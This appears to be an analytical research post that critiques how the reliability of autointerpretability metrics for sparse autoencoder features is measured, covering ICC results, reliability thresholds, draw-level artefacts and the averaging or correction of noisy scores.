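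Cost could still be a reason to drop LLM-Score. In 2024 it cost about $1 per feature per run, so ten runs on a dictionary of 16,384 features would have cost about $164,000, while IN-EmbCos costs very little. That is a good reason to prefer IN-EmbCos for large dictionaries, but it doesn't show whether LLM-Score is valid.

Averaging also reduces only the errors that change from run to run. GPT-4 described the LaTeX feature as mathematical symbols because it was given only a few examples. If it were given the same examples in all ten runs, it would probably make much the same mistake each time, and the average would be a very repeatable score for a bad description. Each run should therefore use new examples.

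Li and colleagues suggest using a larger dataset when a metric's scores vary between batches of text. They dropped three metrics for that reason, but they don't report trying a larger dataset for them, or how those metrics correlate with the ratings. More text might have made IN-UMass, for instance, reliable enough to keep.

### Where the 0.9 threshold comes from

Li and colleagues took the 0.9 threshold from the 1994 edition of Nunnally and Bernstein's textbook. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, looked up what Nunnally had written in the 1978 edition. He gave different figures for different purposes:

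- 0.70 is enough in the early stages of research, when modest instruments save time and effort.
- 0.80 is adequate for basic research, which is concerned with correlations and with differences between group averages.
- 0.90 is the minimum when important decisions depend on a particular person's score, and 0.95 is desirable.

The 1994 edition apparently still linked high reliability thresholds to individual scores. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) cites it for the advice that a test can measure individuals precisely if its reliability exceeds 0.80 or 0.90.

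Correlating a metric with human ratings across 200 features is basic research in Nunnally's sense, so his standard of 0.80 would apply. The 0.9 threshold suits decisions about individual features, such as which ones an engineer will use to steer a model. If LLM-Score's reliability was between 0.80 and 0.90, Li and colleagues excluded it by applying a standard for individual decisions to a study of correlations. If its reliability was below 0.80, it would have failed both standards.

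Researchers more often accept a metric that is too unreliable than drop one too early. Lance and colleagues checked 11 journals from 2000 to 2004 and found 40 articles that cited Nunnally for a reliability threshold of 0.70. Nunnally proposed that threshold for early-stage research, but only four of the articles were about early-stage research or developing a new scale. He also did not tie his figures to Cronbach's alpha or any other way of estimating reliability.

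*Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* calls the advice about individuals misguided because a single score should be judged by its margin of error. A reliability of 0.90 still leaves an error of $\sqrt{1-0.90} = 0.32$ standard deviations. Two features' scores would have to differ by about 0.88 standard deviations to be distinguishable with 95% confidence. If scores are normally distributed, almost half of all pairs of features differ by less than that.

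### Repeating four autointerpretability scores

Van der Ben and colleagues tested the simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity metrics on sparse autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and the multilingual Swiss model Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment. Google's Gemini Flash did all the scoring and wrote the descriptions in all but one comparison.

The researchers varied one part of the procedure at a time:

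- **Corpus.** They compared scores from the Pile (the mixed collection of text used to train the autoencoders), C4 (web pages), Wikipedia and computer code.
- **Draw.** They made five random selections of ten passages from the 100 that activated the feature most.
- **Describing model.** They compared descriptions by Gemini Flash with descriptions by GPT-4o mini.
- **Wording.** They scored each description and three paraphrases of it on the same passages.

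They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within features}}}$$

It estimates the reliability of a single score, so it can go directly into the Spearman–Brown formula. The table lists Pythia first and Apertus second.

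| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Apart from fuzzing, the scores stay largely consistent when only the wording changes. This result may slightly overstate their consistency, because Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases. When GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia, purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46, but simulation and detection stayed at about 0.8 or higher. The choice of passages matters much more. Across different draws of passages, no score reached 0.5, the minimum that van der Ben and colleagues recommend.

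A researcher can therefore average out this noise by repeating the draws. For detection on Pythia, the exact ICC is 0.178, so reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take about 42 draws, or between 30 and 63 across the ICC's 95% confidence interval (0.126 to 0.232). Reaching 0.5 would take only five. On Apertus, reaching 0.9 would take about 118 draws.

The draw experiment on Pythia took 5,970 language-model calls and about six hours. That is roughly five calls per feature and draw, presumably one to write the description and one for each score. Detection alone would need two. At two calls each, 42 draws for each of the autoencoder's 16,384 features would take nearly 1.4 million calls, or about 57 days at the same speed, although researchers could run many calls at once. Since there are only 100 passages to draw from, testing each description on all of them might be more efficient.

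Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that fuzzing is unreliable under every kind of variation. But Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.77 between fuzzing scores and people's accuracy at spotting intruders. Unless the two measures shared some of their errors, fuzzing scores must have had a reliability of at least $0.77^2 \approx 0.59$ in that study.

The low ICCs may be due more to how van der Ben and colleagues ran the test than to fuzzing itself. The average fuzzing score on both models was only 0.51 to 0.57, and guessing would give 0.50. If Gemini Flash could hardly do the task, the scores would reflect few real differences between features, which would keep the ICC low. Dropping fuzzing because of this result would mean rejecting the metric because one version of it failed.

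### Negative coefficients

Simulation has a negative ICC across draws, which van der Ben and colleagues interpret to mean that its feature rankings are "less consistent than chance". On Pythia, the confidence interval runs from −0.073 to 0.036, so the true value could be zero or slightly positive. The interval for purity on Pythia also includes zero. On Apertus, the intervals for both metrics lie entirely below zero, but that doesn't show that the rankings tend to reverse.

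The version of the ICC used for draws counts any change in a feature's score between draws as error, even if every feature changes by the same amount. Suppose three features score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on one draw and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on the next. The features rank in the same order on both draws, but the ICC is −0.72.

Something like this happened in the experiment. The average simulation scores on the five draws were:

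| Model | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Apertus | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |

These are averages over 239 features for Pythia and 159 for Apertus. If the program had chosen passages independently for each feature, chance would move the averages by only about 0.02. Instead, they range over more than half a point and rise and fall together in two models that share no features. Purity shows a similar match between the models.

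One possible cause is that the program used the same random seed for every feature. Each draw would then take passages from the same positions in every feature's list of 100. If the lists were sorted by activation strength, some draws would include a wider range of strengths than others, which could raise or lower the simulation score for all features at once. Checking the code would show whether this happened.

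Subtracting each draw's average from its scores would remove the shared movement. Based on the published means, standard deviations and ICCs, the ICC for simulation would then be roughly 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, and the ICC for purity roughly 0.12 and 0.01. The rankings are therefore very unstable, agreeing between draws about as well as chance or slightly better.

In one of the paper's examples, all five descriptions of a feature in Pythia mentioned algebraic or mathematical expressions, yet the feature's simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. After this correction, four of the five scores are between 0.09 below and 0.05 above the average for their draw, and the fifth is 0.46 above it.

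Even after the correction, simulation on Pythia would have to be averaged over about 66 draws to reach a reliability of 0.9. Purity on Apertus, with an ICC of 0.01, would need nearly 900. If the true ICC is zero, averaging can't help because there are no stable differences to recover.

### Ranking features and comparing dictionaries

A score can be steady as an average over a dictionary but noisy for single features. Chanin's SAEBench results suggested this, and the detection scores on Apertus show it directly. Their average stayed between 0.599 and 0.604 over the five draws, although the ICC for single features was only 0.07.

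The same scores measure individual features poorly. On Pythia, detection scores had a standard deviation of about 0.056 across features within a draw, and an ICC of 0.178 implies an error standard deviation of about 0.05. Two features would need to differ by about 0.14, or 2.5 times the standard deviation across features, for a single draw to distinguish them reliably.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the top ten features from different runs. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, and then divided it by the value expected by chance. For detection on Pythia, the overlap between two draws was about twice the chance level, which means that the two lists shared fewer than one feature on average. Between paraphrases, the overlap was 43 times the chance level, or about nine features out of ten.

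A fairly high ICC doesn't guarantee a stable top ten either. For detection on Pythia, the two describing models had an ICC of 0.75, but their top tens shared only about one feature. Ties may be partly responsible. Detection uses yes-or-no answers on ten activating and ten other passages, so the score moves in steps of 0.05. Many features therefore tie, and their order may depend on how the program breaks ties. More test passages would make the scores finer and less noisy.

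When comparing dictionaries, the main question is whether the autoencoder's design affects the score more than the rest of the procedure does. Van der Ben and colleagues divided the variation in scores among five sources. The table shows the percentages, again with Pythia first.

| Score | Corpus | Draw | Describing model | Wording | Autoencoder design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
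| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The paper's main text gives some different figures, including 59% instead of 50% for simulation draws on Pythia. Each row adds up to about 100%, which leaves no share for differences between features, although the statistical model includes them. The percentages therefore can't show how reliable the scores are. They also depend on which conditions the researchers chose, and including computer code among the corpora probably increased the corpus share.

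The results are still a strong reason not to compare autointerpretability scores from papers that used different procedures, but they don't rule out comparing designs within one procedure. With everything else fixed, the standard autoencoder for Pythia averaged 0.756 on simulation and the Matryoshka one averaged 0.602, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. If each average covers about 250 features, the difference is about five standard errors.

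The paper calls all the differences on Apertus small, but its means and standard deviations imply a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations between BatchTopK and Matryoshka on detection. These comparisons used one set of conditions, so someone would need to repeat them on several draws. Using the same draws for every design would cancel any effect that raises or lowers all their scores equally.

### Noise and real differences between corpora

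A feature's score may change between corpora because the feature itself behaves differently in them. One feature in Pythia responds to bacteria and infections in ordinary text and to computer viruses in code. Its simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88, perhaps because both descriptions capture part of a broader concept. Another feature was described in terms of products and services on the Pile, where it scored 0.81, and disclosures and directives on Wikipedia, where it scored 0.44. The feature may be harder to describe on Wikipedia, or the selected passages may have happened to be unhelpful.

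Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that noise must be at least partly responsible, because results also differ between the Pile and C4, both general collections of text. They report that the top tens from these two corpora overlap at 0.68 times the chance level on both models. However, their table lists 0.68 as the figure for Pythia across all the corpora and 0.97 as the figure for Apertus, so it is unclear how closely the Pile and C4 agree.

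Repeating the draws within each corpus would separate the two explanations. If a feature scored 0.80 and 0.78 on two draws from the Pile, and 0.45 and 0.47 on two draws from Wikipedia, the difference between corpora would probably be real. If it scored 0.80 and 0.45 on the Pile and 0.78 and 0.47 on Wikipedia, the corpora would look the same and the variation would come from the draws. Van der Ben and colleagues varied corpora and draws in separate experiments, so their corpus results mix the effects of both.

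Averaging a metric over draws makes it more reliable by removing noise, but averaging over corpora can remove information that a user needs. Someone monitoring a model that writes code should know how a feature behaves on code, even if the feature is easier to understand on other text. A low ICC across corpora may then be a reason to report a separate score for each corpus.

### Excluding, averaging or correcting

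Excluding every metric with reliability below 0.9 takes little effort and keeps people from relying on noisy scores for individual features. But applied to single draws, the rule would remove all four autointerpretability scores on both models before anyone had compared them with human judgements. It would keep IN-EmbDist, which agrees poorly with human judgements, and TPP at top-500, which is fairly repeatable but gives lower scores to better-trained autoencoders.

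A second rule is to average several runs and then test reliability again. This improves the scores, so it is the best option for anyone who needs to choose particular features. To work out how many runs they need, researchers can first estimate the reliability of one run on a small sample of features. They may be able to afford ten runs, but probably not 900. Retesting matters because reliability will rise more slowly than the formula predicts if the runs share errors across features. It won't reveal a mistake that is the same in every run, such as GPT-4's description of the LaTeX feature, so the averaged scores still need to be compared with human judgments.

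The third rule is to keep the noisy metric and report its correlation with the ratings both before and after correcting for attenuation. This requires only enough repeated runs to estimate reliability, and it can show whether fully repairing the metric is worth the effort. For LLM-Score, if reliability were 0.70, the observed correlation of 0.70 would rise to 0.84 after correction.

Correction is much less certain when reliability is low. If detection had an observed correlation of 0.30 with human ratings, its ICC of 0.178 would give a corrected correlation of 0.71. But given the ICC's confidence interval, the corrected value could be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.85, before counting the uncertainty in the 0.30. The correction is impossible when the ICC is zero or less.

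Measuring reliability first is still sensible, because the result shows how many runs a fair test of validity would need. A metric like LLM-Score should be tested for validity even if the reliability of a single run is below 0.9. It makes more sense to drop purity on Apertus, at least until someone changes how the passages are chosen and finds stable differences between features.
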